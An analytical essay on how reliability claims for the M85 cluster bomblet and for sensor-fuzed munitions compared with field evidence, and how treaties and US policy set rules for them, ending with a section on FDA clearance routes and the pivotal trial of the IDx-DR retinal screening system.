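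King and colleagues describe what has to happen for an M85 to explode. A time fuze sets off a small charge in the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground. The charge pushes the bomblets out of the back of the shell, still spinning fast. In each bomblet, the spin throws a locking pin outwards. A ribbon unfurls, drags in the air and unscrews the striker (a pointed pin) from a small slide that holds the detonator. The spin can then move the slide until the detonator lies under the striker, which arms the bomblet. When the bomblet hits the ground, the striker drops onto the detonator and the main charge explodes.

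The self-destruct fuze backs up the impact fuze. As the slide moves across, a small hammer swings and lights a powder train that burns for about 15 seconds. If the impact fuze has failed, the powder should set off the detonator five to seven seconds after the bomblet lands. The back-up therefore starts only if the slide has moved, and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuze. Israel Military Industries, the state-owned manufacturer, developed this design because comparable American bomblets failed so often.

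### Who relied on the claim

The company reported that it had made more than 60 million M85s by 2002, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. Firms in Germany, Romania, Switzerland and Argentina assembled or produced them under licence. The M85's selling point was a claimed failure rate under 1 per cent. Norway adopted that limit as national policy in July 2004 and announced that it would apply in any weather or terrain. When governments began to discuss a ban in 2007, Britain circulated a draft that would have prohibited only bomblets without a "fail-safe mechanism". Other states wanted to exempt any bomblet that failed less than 1 per cent of the time.

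Britain had already used the M85 in Iraq in 2003, when the Royal Artillery fired 2,098 shells containing 102,802 bomblets into the south of the country, mostly around Basra. The Ministry of Defence told Landmine Action in a 2007 email that commanders had assumed 0.74 per cent would fail. That figure matches a British acceptance test in which 22 of 2,940 bomblets failed. The test was too small to establish a failure rate under 1 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence, even for conditions on the test range. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, a test of that size would still produce 22 or fewer failures about one time in ten.

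In April 2003 Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, gave Parliament a different figure, telling MPs that the shell had a "proven maximum bomblet failure rate of 2 per cent", according to Hansard (2003), the official record. An MP then asked what independent evidence the ministry had gathered. Ingram cited the acceptance tests and some artillery tests from 1994, and gave a reliability target of at least 95 per cent, which allowed up to five duds in every hundred (also in Hansard). The acceptance tests were hardly independent. Rappert found that the manufacturer's own bomb-disposal staff had monitored the firings and that the manufacturer had tested samples of the self-destruct fuze before assembly.

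These answers cited no legal review, although Britain told other governments in 2005 that it conducted "legality reviews for new weapons". There is better evidence of how the ministry treated duds in its legal judgements on another weapon, the air-dropped BL755 cluster bomb. Moyes (2007), in *Explosive remnants of war (ERW) and proportionality assessments under International Humanitarian Law*, reproduces his correspondence with the ministry. He asked whether officers had considered the danger from duds when they judged attacks in Kosovo and Iraq to be proportionate. The ministry said they had but, when asked whether it had evidence of this, said it did not. When he pressed the point, it replied that guidance existed but was secret.

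Commanders at least had a claimed failure rate for the M85, 1 per cent, but relying on it may have done harm. Human Rights Watch concluded after the war that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces into taking less care.

The ministry also missed an opportunity to check the figure. In February 2004 it told Parliament that it evaluated all its equipment after every operation (Hansard 2004). Three weeks earlier, according to Rappert, Ingram had said that nobody had assessed the artillery cluster shells in Iraq. By May, clearance teams had removed about 5,800 bomblets from the British sector, but the records did not show their type or country of origin. The British M85s would have left about 760 duds at a failure rate of 0.74 per cent, and more than 10,000 at 10 per cent. Sorting the bomblets by type would have given a rough idea of which rate was closer to the truth.

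The only remaining evidence is anecdotal and comes from Basra. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who served under British command there, remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent. Britain bought another 20,100 of the shells in the financial year 2003–04, according to Hansard.

### Counting duds in olive groves

Israel did not release data on where it had fired M85s in its 2006 war with Hezbollah, or how many. King and colleagues therefore had to work out from evidence on the ground how many bomblets had fallen and how many had failed. They started with 107 recorded strike locations. Clearance crews had used the name "M85" for two bomblets with identical bodies, only one of which had a self-destruct fuze, so the early counts could not be used to judge that fuze. The researchers told the two apart by the fuze, photographed them as proof, and confirmed 19 locations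 as M85 sites. They analysed six in detail. At four of the six, a specially trained team cleared the surface, searched the soil to a depth of 20 cm with detectors, and continued until it was 50 metres beyond the last find.

To count the shells, the team looked for what each one leaves behind, such as the empty casing and its crater, the base, and the plate that pushes the bomblets out. Three sites had enough of this evidence for a firm rate:

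| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 4 | 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers resolved most doubts in the weapon's favour. At CBU 804 they assumed four shells, although three was more likely and would have made the failure rate about 13 per cent. They also left out three duds that the Lebanese army said it had removed, because they could not verify the positions. At CBU 601 Alpha, three more shells had crashed unopened or opened too close to the ground, scattering 43 duds. The study excluded these because they reveal little about the bomblet's reliability, although they were still a hazard to the landowner. With them included, a quarter of the bomblets at that site failed. Conditions were also favourable, with mostly hard ground,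 light vegetation, good weather and professional gunners who were not under fire.

Eight shells are a small sample, and a site entered the records only if somebody had found duds there. King and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but it cannot account for the result. If each bomblet had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds and so be missing from the records. Most recorded strikes would have one dud each, and only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more.

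The age of the ammunition is a better objection. The duds found in Lebanon dated from 1990, which made them 16 years old, and a British minister gave the British version a shelf life of ten years (Hansard, 2004). King and colleagues doubt that age made much difference to well-kept ammunition, though they accept that powder delays age faster than other parts. Age may explain some of the gap. But the shells fired at Basra were bought in 1996 and were well within their shelf life, and Furunes still saw several duds per shell.

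After a brief visit to another Lebanese site, one clearance group estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent, though it expected a full search to find more duds. The study was not designed to estimate an average for the whole of Lebanon, so "around 10 per cent" is best read as the rate at the sites it could measure. Buried duds continued to cause casualties after the first clearance. In April 2007 an M85 killed a woman working in her garden in Aynata, in an area where teams had already removed M85s from the surface.

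### Why the tests looked so much better

Tests of nearly the same bomblet had produced much lower rates:

| Test | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance test | 2,940 | 22 | 0.74% |
| British stock, fired in Norway in 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian stock, 2006, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian stock, 2006, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |

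Governments then averaged their test results. Britain merged its two tests into a rate of 1.9 per cent, and Ingram told Parliament in April 2007 that the average was about 2 per cent, in an answer reprinted by Battle Updates (2007). Norway published an average of 1.11 per cent for 2006, which does not show the effect of the propellant. A larger charge makes the shell leave the gun faster and spin faster, and in Norway the failure rate rose once the spin exceeded about 160 turns a second. The Norwegian guns could take five units of propellant, but British and Israeli guns with longer barrels could take six, so the trial did not cover the hardest firing the bomblet might have to survive.

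The spin that arms the M85 can also damage it. As the stacks fly apart, the fuze of one bomblet can catch in the base of its neighbour, squashing the slot that the slide moves in, so that the slide jams and the bomblet never arms. Other duds had lost their ribbons or been hit by fragments from bomblets that exploded in mid-air.

On the hard gravel of the Norwegian range, the back-up fuze operated only 35 times and set off 26 bomblets. Without it, 130 of the 9,408 bomblets would have been duds instead of 104, a failure rate of 1.38 per cent. The feature meant to justify an exemption from the ban therefore lowered the failure rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

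Norway once planted spruce trees on the range to see whether vegetation mattered, and no bomblets caught in them, but in Lebanon many were left hanging in olive trees. The 2006 trial also did not include firing in bad weather. The army stopped firing for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because its noise interfered with the microphones recording the explosions.

### Why two fuzes did not multiply the safety

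A back-up fuze is attractive because a bomblet is then left unexploded only if both fuzes fail. Suppose the impact fuze fails on 5 per cent of bomblets and the self-destruct fuze on 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, both fuzes fail on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, of bomblets, which meets a 1 per cent limit.

A shared cause removes much of that protection. Let $c$ be the share of bomblets that never arm, so that neither fuze can work. Among the armed ones, let $a$ be the failure rate of the impact fuze and $b$ that of the back-up, still independent of each other. Then

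$$\text{failure rate} = c + (1-c)\,ab$$

If $a$ and $b$ are 5 and 10 per cent, a $c$ of 1 per cent raises the failure rate from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, and a $c$ of 5 per cent raises it to about 5.5 per cent. Improving the self-destruct fuze cannot bring the rate below $c$.

In the Norwegian trial, held under good conditions, 95 of the 104 duds had not armed. This puts $c$ at 1.01 per cent of all the bomblets fired, so even a perfect self-destruct fuze would have left the M85 just above Norway's limit. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that opened normally had not armed, which implies a $c$ of roughly 5 per cent at the measured sites.

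The other half of the duds had armed, but both fuzes had failed. A faulty detonator would explain this, because both fuzes need it. The powder in some of these duds had burned, as it should, without setting off the bomblet.

The shared detonator may also explain a gap in the figures for the back-up, the self-destruct fuze. The manufacturer's trials indicated that it would work in 97 per cent of armed bomblets, according to a British letter quoted by Human Rights Watch, but in Norway it worked in only 74 per cent of the 35 cases that tested it. The sample is small, but a fuze that works 97 per cent of the time would almost never fail nine times in 35. The two figures measure different things. In use, the back-up matters only when the impact fuze has already failed, and one reason for that failure is a dead detonator. Bomblets that need the back-up are therefore more likely than average to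 have a fault that disables it too. Testing the self-destruct fuze on its own before assembly cannot reveal this, so a buyer needs to know how often the back-up works when the main fuze has failed in real firings.

### 7 per cent or 0.7 per cent

Some governments and manufacturers preferred to measure the "hazardous" or "dangerous" dud rate, which counts only duds that have armed. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and bomblets, gives an example in its presentation *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*. A test of 5,000 bomblets leaves 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7 per cent but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 per cent, so the test meets a 1 per cent limit only if unarmed duds are left out.

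Counting only armed duds also lowers the failure rates from real tests. Norway's rate falls from 1.11 per cent to 0.1 per cent, because only nine of the duds had armed, and the rate in the British acceptance test falls from 0.74 per cent to 0.2 per cent. In 2007 Germany proposed that states stop using bomblets with a dangerous dud rate of 1 per cent or more. If one dud in ten is armed, as in the Norwegian trial, a bomblet could fail nearly 10 per cent of the time and still meet that limit.

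Israel Military Industries used the confusion between hazardous dud rates and overall failure rates to its advantage. In a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry in February 2007, it compared the M85's advertised hazardous dud rate of 0.06 per cent with what were evidently overall failure rates of 20 to 40 per cent for American bomblets. At the measured sites in Lebanon, the M85's hazardous dud rate was around 5 per cent, some 80 times the advertised figure.

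Leaving unarmed duds out of the count makes sense only if they are safe. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment thought they were and designed tests to prove it. It put unarmed duds from the 2006 trial into cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen of the 93 M85s (19 per cent) exploded. Dropping duds 12 metres onto a steel floor set off only 2.4 per cent of the M85s, but tests with inert bomblets showed that a single hammer blow could arm one. Half an hour in a cement mixer is rougher treatment than most duds get, so the 19 per cent figure does not measure the risk of picking one up. The tests still show that unarmed duds should be counted.

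### Dublin, 2008

Governments launched negotiations in Oslo in February 2007 to prohibit cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Almost all were prepared to give up older bomblets with no self-destruct fuze, but they argued about the M85 and similar bomblets. The study of the Lebanese sites came out in December 2007, five months before the final conference.

King and colleagues argued against any exemption based on quality, for reasons that went beyond the M85's poor record. Governments would have to agree on the ground, weather and propellant charges for the tests, and then publish the results, which few had done. They would also have to decide whether a weapon could pass if its average failure rate met the limit but its rate at high charge exceeded it. Even a reliable bomblet would leave many duds, because armies fire bomblets in such large numbers. An estimated four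 million bomblets of all types fell on southern Lebanon, so a 1 per cent failure rate would still have meant about 40,000 duds.

The British ministry was defending the M85 until the last weeks. DefenceTalk's *Use of Cluster Bombs* (2008) carried its statement of 1 May that the weapon had been "highly effective against Iraqi armour" and had helped to save the lives of British personnel. But the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the Dublin conference adopted on 30 May, contains no exemption for bomblets simply because they destroy themselves. (It does exempt a narrow class of munitions that detect individual targets.)

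In *M85 study revisited*, Østern (2025) recalls that the study informed the negotiations. She co-wrote the study, so she is not a neutral judge of its influence, but its field evidence did contradict the main factual argument for the exemption. Britain finished destroying its stock of 190,828 cluster munitions in December 2013, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*.

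### The claim returns

Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention. Its notification, which Østern quotes, cited "significant advancements in the technology and precision of cluster munitions". Lithuania said it was committed to adopting munitions with better safety mechanisms and self-destruct features, which would minimise humanitarian concerns. The quoted passage does not name a munition or give a failure rate.

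Norwegian People's Aid responded in September 2025 by reissuing the M85 study by King and colleagues with its text unchanged and a new foreword. According to the foreword, no bomblet can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. Manufacturers, notably in Russia, have developed new self-destruct mechanisms, but the foreword maintains that nothing on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It does not examine each new model, so it cannot rule out that a better bomblet exists. But a state that justifies its withdrawal by citing better technology should be the one to produce the evidence.

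That evidence would be hard to gather. To support a claim that a back-up fails in fewer than 5 per cent of the cases where it is needed, a tester needs 59 such cases without a failure. On hard gravel, at the rate such cases occurred in Norway, that would mean firing about 16,000 bomblets. Such cases would be more frequent on soft ground, but searching mud and undergrowth for live duds is slow and dangerous. Testers could disable the impact fuze, but this would understate how often both fuzes fail together.

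The military case for cluster munitions does not depend on the claimed failure rate. In *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025), the British think tank Policy Exchange called on Britain to leave both the Convention and the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. The former Defence Secretary Ben Wallace wrote the foreword. According to The National (2025), the paper argues that cluster bombs could halt a fast Russian advance because they can "saturate and destroy" concentrated armour. In the same month, Poland's Prime Minister, Donald Tusk, asked his defence ministry to prepare the legal ground for leaving both treaties.

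British ministers had long made a related argument. According to Hansard, Ingram told Parliament in May 2004 that without cluster bombs the forces would have to fire many more ordinary bombs and shells, some of which might go astray and kill civilians. A government that expects an invasion may also decide that it would rather clear duds from its own fields than lose those fields to the invader, a serious argument that does not depend on a low failure rate.

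Norwegian People's Aid replies that cluster weapons leave far more duds than other weapons. If 10 per cent of warheads and bomblets fail, 500 American ATACMS missiles with a single warhead leave 50 duds, while 500 of the cluster version, with 950 bomblets each, leave 47,500. The comparison is a little unfair because one cluster missile might replace several ordinary ones, but even if it replaced ten, the ordinary missiles would leave only 500 duds. Those duds would be much bigger, though data Rappert cites from Laos and elsewhere suggest that people have fewer accidents with large items than with small ones.

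The organisation also argues that the military value of cluster munitions is overstated, because newer weapons can do the same job. The alternatives it names include modern high-explosive shells, guided weapons with a single warhead, and sensor-fuzed weapons. These could stop a column of tanks as well as cluster shells only if an army had enough of them and they worked well enough, and the foreword gives no figures for quantity or performance.

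## Sensor-fuzed weapons and the treaty exemption for target detection

The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons that find their own targets. A sensor-fuzed munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases submunitions (bomblets and similar devices), each of which scans the ground for a vehicle and is meant to attack only if it detects one. The makers claim, as the M85's maker did, that these weapons leave very few duds. They also claim that the sensor can distinguish an armoured vehicle from everything else in the area.

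### Four seconds of searching

*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how BONUS, a Swedish-French artillery shell, searches for targets. The shell releases two submunitions high above the target area. Each one unfolds small wings, then spins 15 times a second while falling at 45 metres a second. Its sensor points down at an angle, so it scans the ground in a tightening spiral and covers 32,000 square metres in less than four seconds.

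The current Mk II has an infrared sensor for heat and a laser that measures shape. The warhead fires only if both readings match a stored profile, so it should not fire at anything too high, too low or too wide, or with the wrong heat signal. On a match, the explosive folds a metal dish into a slug that hits the vehicle's thin roof armour at more than 2 km a second. If the submunition finds no match in time, it should destroy itself in the air or, failing that, when it hits the ground. If it is still intact, its battery runs down and the fuze stops working. The explosive remains, so Jenzen-Jones warns that even these duds are not inherently safe.

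The sensor therefore recognises a warm object of about the right size and shape. A bus with a hot engine may nearly fit that description, and a well-covered tank may not. The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack 155 BONUS In Ukraine* (2023) reports that a Russian Telegram channel suggested hiding a vehicle's heat with polythene and obscuring its shape. Jenzen-Jones reports that recent models are better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, but that older models still in service can do so only to a limited extent. The first version of BONUS had no laser and relied on heat alone. No version can detect who is using a vehicle. An armoured ambulance, which the law of war protects, can have the same profile as a troop carrier.

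Every civilian vehicle in the search area is another chance for a mistake. If the sensor wrongly accepts each one with probability $q$, independently of the others, and there are $n$ of them and no tanks, the chance that the submunition attacks a civilian vehicle is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 20 vehicles and an invented error rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 18 per cent. At an error rate of 5 per cent it is 64 per cent. A buyer would need to know the real $q$ for buses, lorries and tractors, but Jenzen-Jones gives no error rates for any of the five weapons in the study.

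### Five conditions and no test

Article 2(2)(c) of the Convention says that a weapon is not a cluster munition if it has five characteristics, which are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from duds. It must have all five. Jenzen-Jones applied them to several weapons, including BONUS, the German SMArt 155 shell and the American CBU-105 bomb:

| Condition | CBU-105 | SMArt 155 | BONUS Mk II |
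|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | No (40) | Yes (2) | Yes (2) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No (3.4 kg) | Yes (6–7 kg) | Yes (6.5 kg) |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An official could check every criterion on the list by weighing the submunitions and reading the design documents. The clause sets no maximum failure rate, no minimum share of correct targets, and no testing requirement. It also says "target object" rather than "military objective", and that wording could cover a civilian object such as a school bus. The Convention comes closest to a performance requirement when it defines a self-destruction mechanism as one that "secures the destruction" of the munition,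 but it doesn't specify how reliable the mechanism must be.

Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) follows the treaty's approach. It exempts munitions whose submunitions are "designed to detect and engage" a single object, without setting a performance figure. Summaries sometimes restate this design requirement as an ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014), written for the US Congress, says the treaty does not prohibit munitions that "can" detect and engage a single target.

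Jenzen-Jones finds that SADARM, an American artillery shell with two submunitions, meets all five conditions for the exemption. It would meet them whatever its failure rate. But the US Army stopped buying the shell in the 2000 financial year, largely because the submunitions were unreliable and expensive. In Iraq in 2003 the Army fired 108 of the shells and credited them with 48 vehicles, or about one for every 4.5 submunitions. The other submunitions may have found no target, missed or failed.

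States that are bound by Article 36 must still review such a shell before adopting it, and that review could ask for test results.

### Why negotiators exempted these weapons

The talks that led to the Convention started from the position that cluster munitions cause unacceptable harm. States that opposed a complete ban therefore had to show that some types did not endanger civilians, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster Munitions*. Supporters of the M85 relied on its claimed failure rate, which the evidence from Lebanon contradicted. The argument for sensor-fuzed weapons was that they attack individual vehicles instead of saturating an area, and that a shell carrying two submunitions can leave at most two duds.

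A design rule also avoided the arguments about soil, weather and propellant that a percentage limit would have caused. But it meant accepting SMArt 155 and BONUS with almost no evidence from combat. Jenzen-Jones still listed both as unused in combat in 2021. (BONUS's French manufacturer, KNDS, advertises a hit probability "combat proven" by the French Army, but gives no figure with that claim.)

In a 2009 paper on SMArt 155, quoted by Jenzen-Jones, Rae McGrath objected that nobody can show that the limits on number and weight reduce area effects or the danger from duds. Jenzen-Jones attributes the lower risk to electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. McGrath is right about weight. Even a single CBU-105 canister, with four submunitions, would fall under the ban because each submunition is 600 grams too light, and it is hard to see how that protects anyone. The limit on number makes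 more sense because it caps the duds from each shell, though an army can still release as many submunitions as one CBU-105 by firing 20 BONUS shells.

The limits also produce odd results. They ban Russia's SPBE-D submunition in a bomb that carries 15 of them but not in a rocket that carries five. They don't account for the carrier's accuracy either, although the CBU-105 is a guided bomb and the SMArt and BONUS shells are unguided. The American SADARM also qualifies for the exemption, which counts against any suspicion that negotiators set the limits to fit European products while the United States stayed away from the talks.

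### The CBU-105 and the American 1 per cent rule

The CBU-105, a bomb made by Textron Systems, releases ten canisters on parachutes. Near the ground, a rocket motor makes each canister climb and spin, and the canister throws out four disc-shaped submunitions called "skeets", 40 in all. A skeet that finds no target should destroy itself eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground. If it does not, a battery time-out should make it inert within minutes.

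Textron said that these safeguards would eliminate the hazard of unexploded ordnance, according to The World (2015). The claimed reliability was better than 99 per cent. In Textron's publicity material, a US airman who had called in 16 of the bombs near Kirkuk in 2003 credited the weapon with a "zero dud rate". Jenzen-Jones notes that evidence from real use clearly contradicts this.

The reliability figure mattered because the US government had set its own failure limit at 1 per cent. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020) traces the policy to 2001, when Defense Secretary William Cohen required a failure rate below 1 per cent for submunitions produced from 2005. Congress added a 1 per cent limit on exports in December 2007. In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, Defense Secretary Robert Gates extended the limit to use. Under his policy,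 US forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent unexploded "after arming", across the range of intended operational environments, after 2018. Only the CBU-105 qualified, so the Pentagon would have had to give up more than 99.9 per cent of its stock.

This was a stricter rule than the Convention's because it concerned results and named the conditions of use, but it still depended on who measured the results. The Congressional Research Service warned that a weapon might achieve a 1 per cent failure rate under controlled conditions and still leave an appreciable number of duds in mud or trees. During the CCW negotiations on cluster munitions, which failed in 2011, the United States supported an exemption for weapons with a 1 per cent failure rate stated by the manufacturer.

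On 30 November 2017 the Trump administration dropped the 2018 deadline and let senior commanders keep approving older types. New purchases had to meet only one of three criteria: a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, a set of four design features, or not being prohibited by the Convention (which the United States has not joined). A weapon could therefore qualify on design alone. One of the four features is at least useful, as it requires that handling cannot arm an unarmed dud. The M85 bomblet would have failed this requirement, since Norwegian testers showed that one hammer blow could arm it.

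Both versions of the 1 per cent limit exclude some duds. The 2008 wording covers failures "after arming", while the 2017 wording covers submunitions "once properly dispensed" from their canister. A skeet cannot arm until the canister has spun up and released it. If a canister crashes with all four skeets attached, it leaves four explosive charges on the ground, and on a literal reading none of them counts towards the limit.

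### Canisters on the ground in Yemen

In August 2013 the Pentagon signed a contract with Textron for 1,300 CBU-105s for Saudi Arabia. Together they would contain 52,000 skeets, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would leave about 520 duds if the Saudis used them all. US export rules required the buyer to agree to use the weapons only against clearly defined military targets, and never where civilians lived or were known to be present.

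A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen in March 2015. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six CBU-105 attacks there by February 2016, with evidence at three sites of canisters that still had skeets attached. Workers at a cement factory in Amran photographed three such canisters, with eight skeets in total, and another skeet lying loose. A guard at a fort near Sanaa told Human Rights Watch about at least 20 unexploded skeets.

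The investigators did not report how many bombs fell at these two places, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their findings. But at a failure rate of 1 per cent or less, the coalition would have had to drop at least 23 bombs on the quarry in Amran to leave nine duds, and at least 50 on the fort to leave 20. The witnesses described nothing on that scale, and one guard at the fort saw about 12 explosions. Investigators tend to hear about the sites where people find debris, so these attacks may have left more duds than average, but they are still strong evidence against the advertised figure if it covers every skeet in the bomb.

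A resident of al-Amar, in the north, saw about 40 parachutes on 27 April 2015 and then heard around 15 small explosions over the next two hours. If the explosions were skeets, both the eight-second self-destruct and the battery time-out had failed.

The attack on the port of al-Hayma on 12 December 2015 shows that munitions that are not duds can also harm civilians. Wind carried some of the parachutes towards a fishing village 1.5 km away, where munitions hit several houses. A woman lost part of her leg, and fragments wounded her four-year-old daughter and a boy of 15. Human Rights Watch says the sensors cannot detect people. The sensors on some of the skeets may have misidentified something in the village as a vehicle, or the skeets may have self-destructed. Self-destruction is still an explosion, and Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead also fires its slug when this happens. Each skeet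 produces one large slug and 16 smaller ones. The designers added the smaller slugs to hit people and unarmoured vehicles near the target.

Textron's spokesman said that the weapons were "made to target armored-vehicles" and that the company was not in the plane dropping them. The coalition was responsible for choosing the targets, as he implied. But Human Rights Watch found no armoured vehicles, damaged or intact, at any of the strike sites it documented. If there are no armoured vehicles in the area, anything a skeet attacks is the wrong target, however good its sensor is. The Saudi military admitted using the CBU-105 once, in April 2015, and said it had used it against vehicles.

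The Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia in May 2016, after reports of their use in civilian areas. On 30 August Textron announced that it was ending production, citing reduced orders and a political environment that made sales approvals difficult to obtain. As Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor describes them, neither decision followed a new official measurement of the failure rate.

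### The exempt shells in Ukraine

The makers of the two exempt shells also promise few duds. General Dynamics' sales page *155mm SMArt* says the German shell meets the Pentagon's requirements on unexploded ordnance. According to The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*, the manufacturer says extensive German Army trials found a very low failure rate. Neither page gives a percentage.

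Ukraine has used both shells since Russia's full-scale invasion, but the public evidence consists mostly of short videos and photographs. Several videos from the summer of 2022 onwards show something exploding above Russian vehicles. They are often too blurred to show whether the submunition had a parachute, like SMArt, or wings, like BONUS. Other evidence confirms that Ukraine had the German SMArt shells. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian artillerymen use SMArt 155 rounds in Soledar area* describes footage from the 43rd Artillery Brigade, and photographs of a SMArt parachute found near Kreminna appeared in March 2023.

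In January 2023 a Russian Telegram channel published pictures of a BONUS submunition, reportedly from the Donetsk region, that had neither attacked a target nor destroyed itself. One dud is consistent with a failure rate well under or well over 1 per cent. Ukrainian units have good reason to publish hits and Russian channels to publish duds, so the number of each online is weak evidence of how often they happen. An independent estimate would need the number of shells fired and a systematic search of the ground, as in Lebanon. Even a high hit rate at the front, where most warm vehicles are probably military, would not show how the sensors perform on a road with civilian traffic.

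Governments have bought more BONUS and SMArt shells anyway. By March 2020 the US Army had expanded an order for BONUS to 3,379 shells for $245 million, partly to replace its older cluster shells. In late 2022 Germany agreed to spend €97.4 million to restart production of SMArt's electronics.

In February 2026 UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that Ukrainian forces had also dropped a BONUS shell from a heavy drone, and that the shell then attacked a Russian Buk air-defence launcher. A dropped shell does not have the speed or spin of one fired from a howitzer, so failure rates from artillery trials may not apply to it. It would still meet the Convention's five conditions, because none of them depends on how a shell reaches the target.

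## A retinal screening system and the US routes to clearance

US medical-device law can require a test of the device, whereas the treaty exemption for sensor-fuzed weapons does not require anyone to test the sensor. The FDA got good evidence for IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease, from a trial in ordinary clinics with pass marks fixed in advance. Most AI devices reach the American market with much less evidence, largely because of the regulatory route their makers take.

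### Three routes to market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III). Manufacturers of devices in every class must follow manufacturing quality rules and report injuries and malfunctions.

On the 510(k) route, the maker picks a device that is already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own device is substantially equivalent. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because the standard is relative, a mediocre predicate makes it easier for a mediocre successor to pass. The route does not generally require clinical trials, though some applications include them.

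De Novo is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. The maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA writes "special controls", which are rules for that device and all later ones of the same type. PMA is for high-risk devices, such as the melanoma detector MelaFind. It also requires reasonable assurance, and the maker normally needs clinical trials of that particular device. Reviewers judge reasonable assurance mainly by whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, not by a percentage.

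| Route | What the maker must show | AI devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | 40 |
| PMA | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, for a high-risk device | 21 |

The counts come from *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) and total 1,614 devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and none uses generative AI. The FDA compiles its list from public information and does not claim that it is complete.

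### A trial in ten clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Doctors can treat it well if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

IDx, an Iowa company now called Digital Diagnostics, built IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) to find retinopathy in primary care, where there is no eye specialist. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks that the images are good enough, several others look for particular signs of disease such as small haemorrhages, and a last one combines their outputs into a single answer. Without a doctor having to read the images, the system reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre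 of the retina.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind this classification claim. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes with a different camera and made a scan that measures swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the system's results.

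IDx paid for the trial, and the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, was the lead author, so the safeguards against interference matter. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and held the system and its results in escrow, so that IDx had no access to either until the trial ended. Another contractor managed the data and audited the sites. By contrast, the M85's manufacturer had its own staff monitor the firings in the British acceptance tests.

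Partway through, recruiters began to look for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, because the trial needed more people with the disease. This "enrichment" can make the healthy patients less typical, so the statisticians had planned a correction:

| | Observed | Corrected for enrichment | 95% interval | Had to rule out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
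| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, gives intervals of 81.9 to 92.9 per cent and 86.9 to 93.1 per cent for the observed figures.

The trial had two sets of thresholds. Under the statistical plan, it succeeded if the data ruled out a sensitivity as low as 75 per cent and a specificity as low as 77.5 per cent, which they did. The paper also reports that the system exceeded its 85 per cent endpoint for sensitivity. The estimate was 87.2 per cent, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8 per cent, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85 per cent. Establishing this with the same estimate would have required nearly 900 patients with the disease instead of 198.

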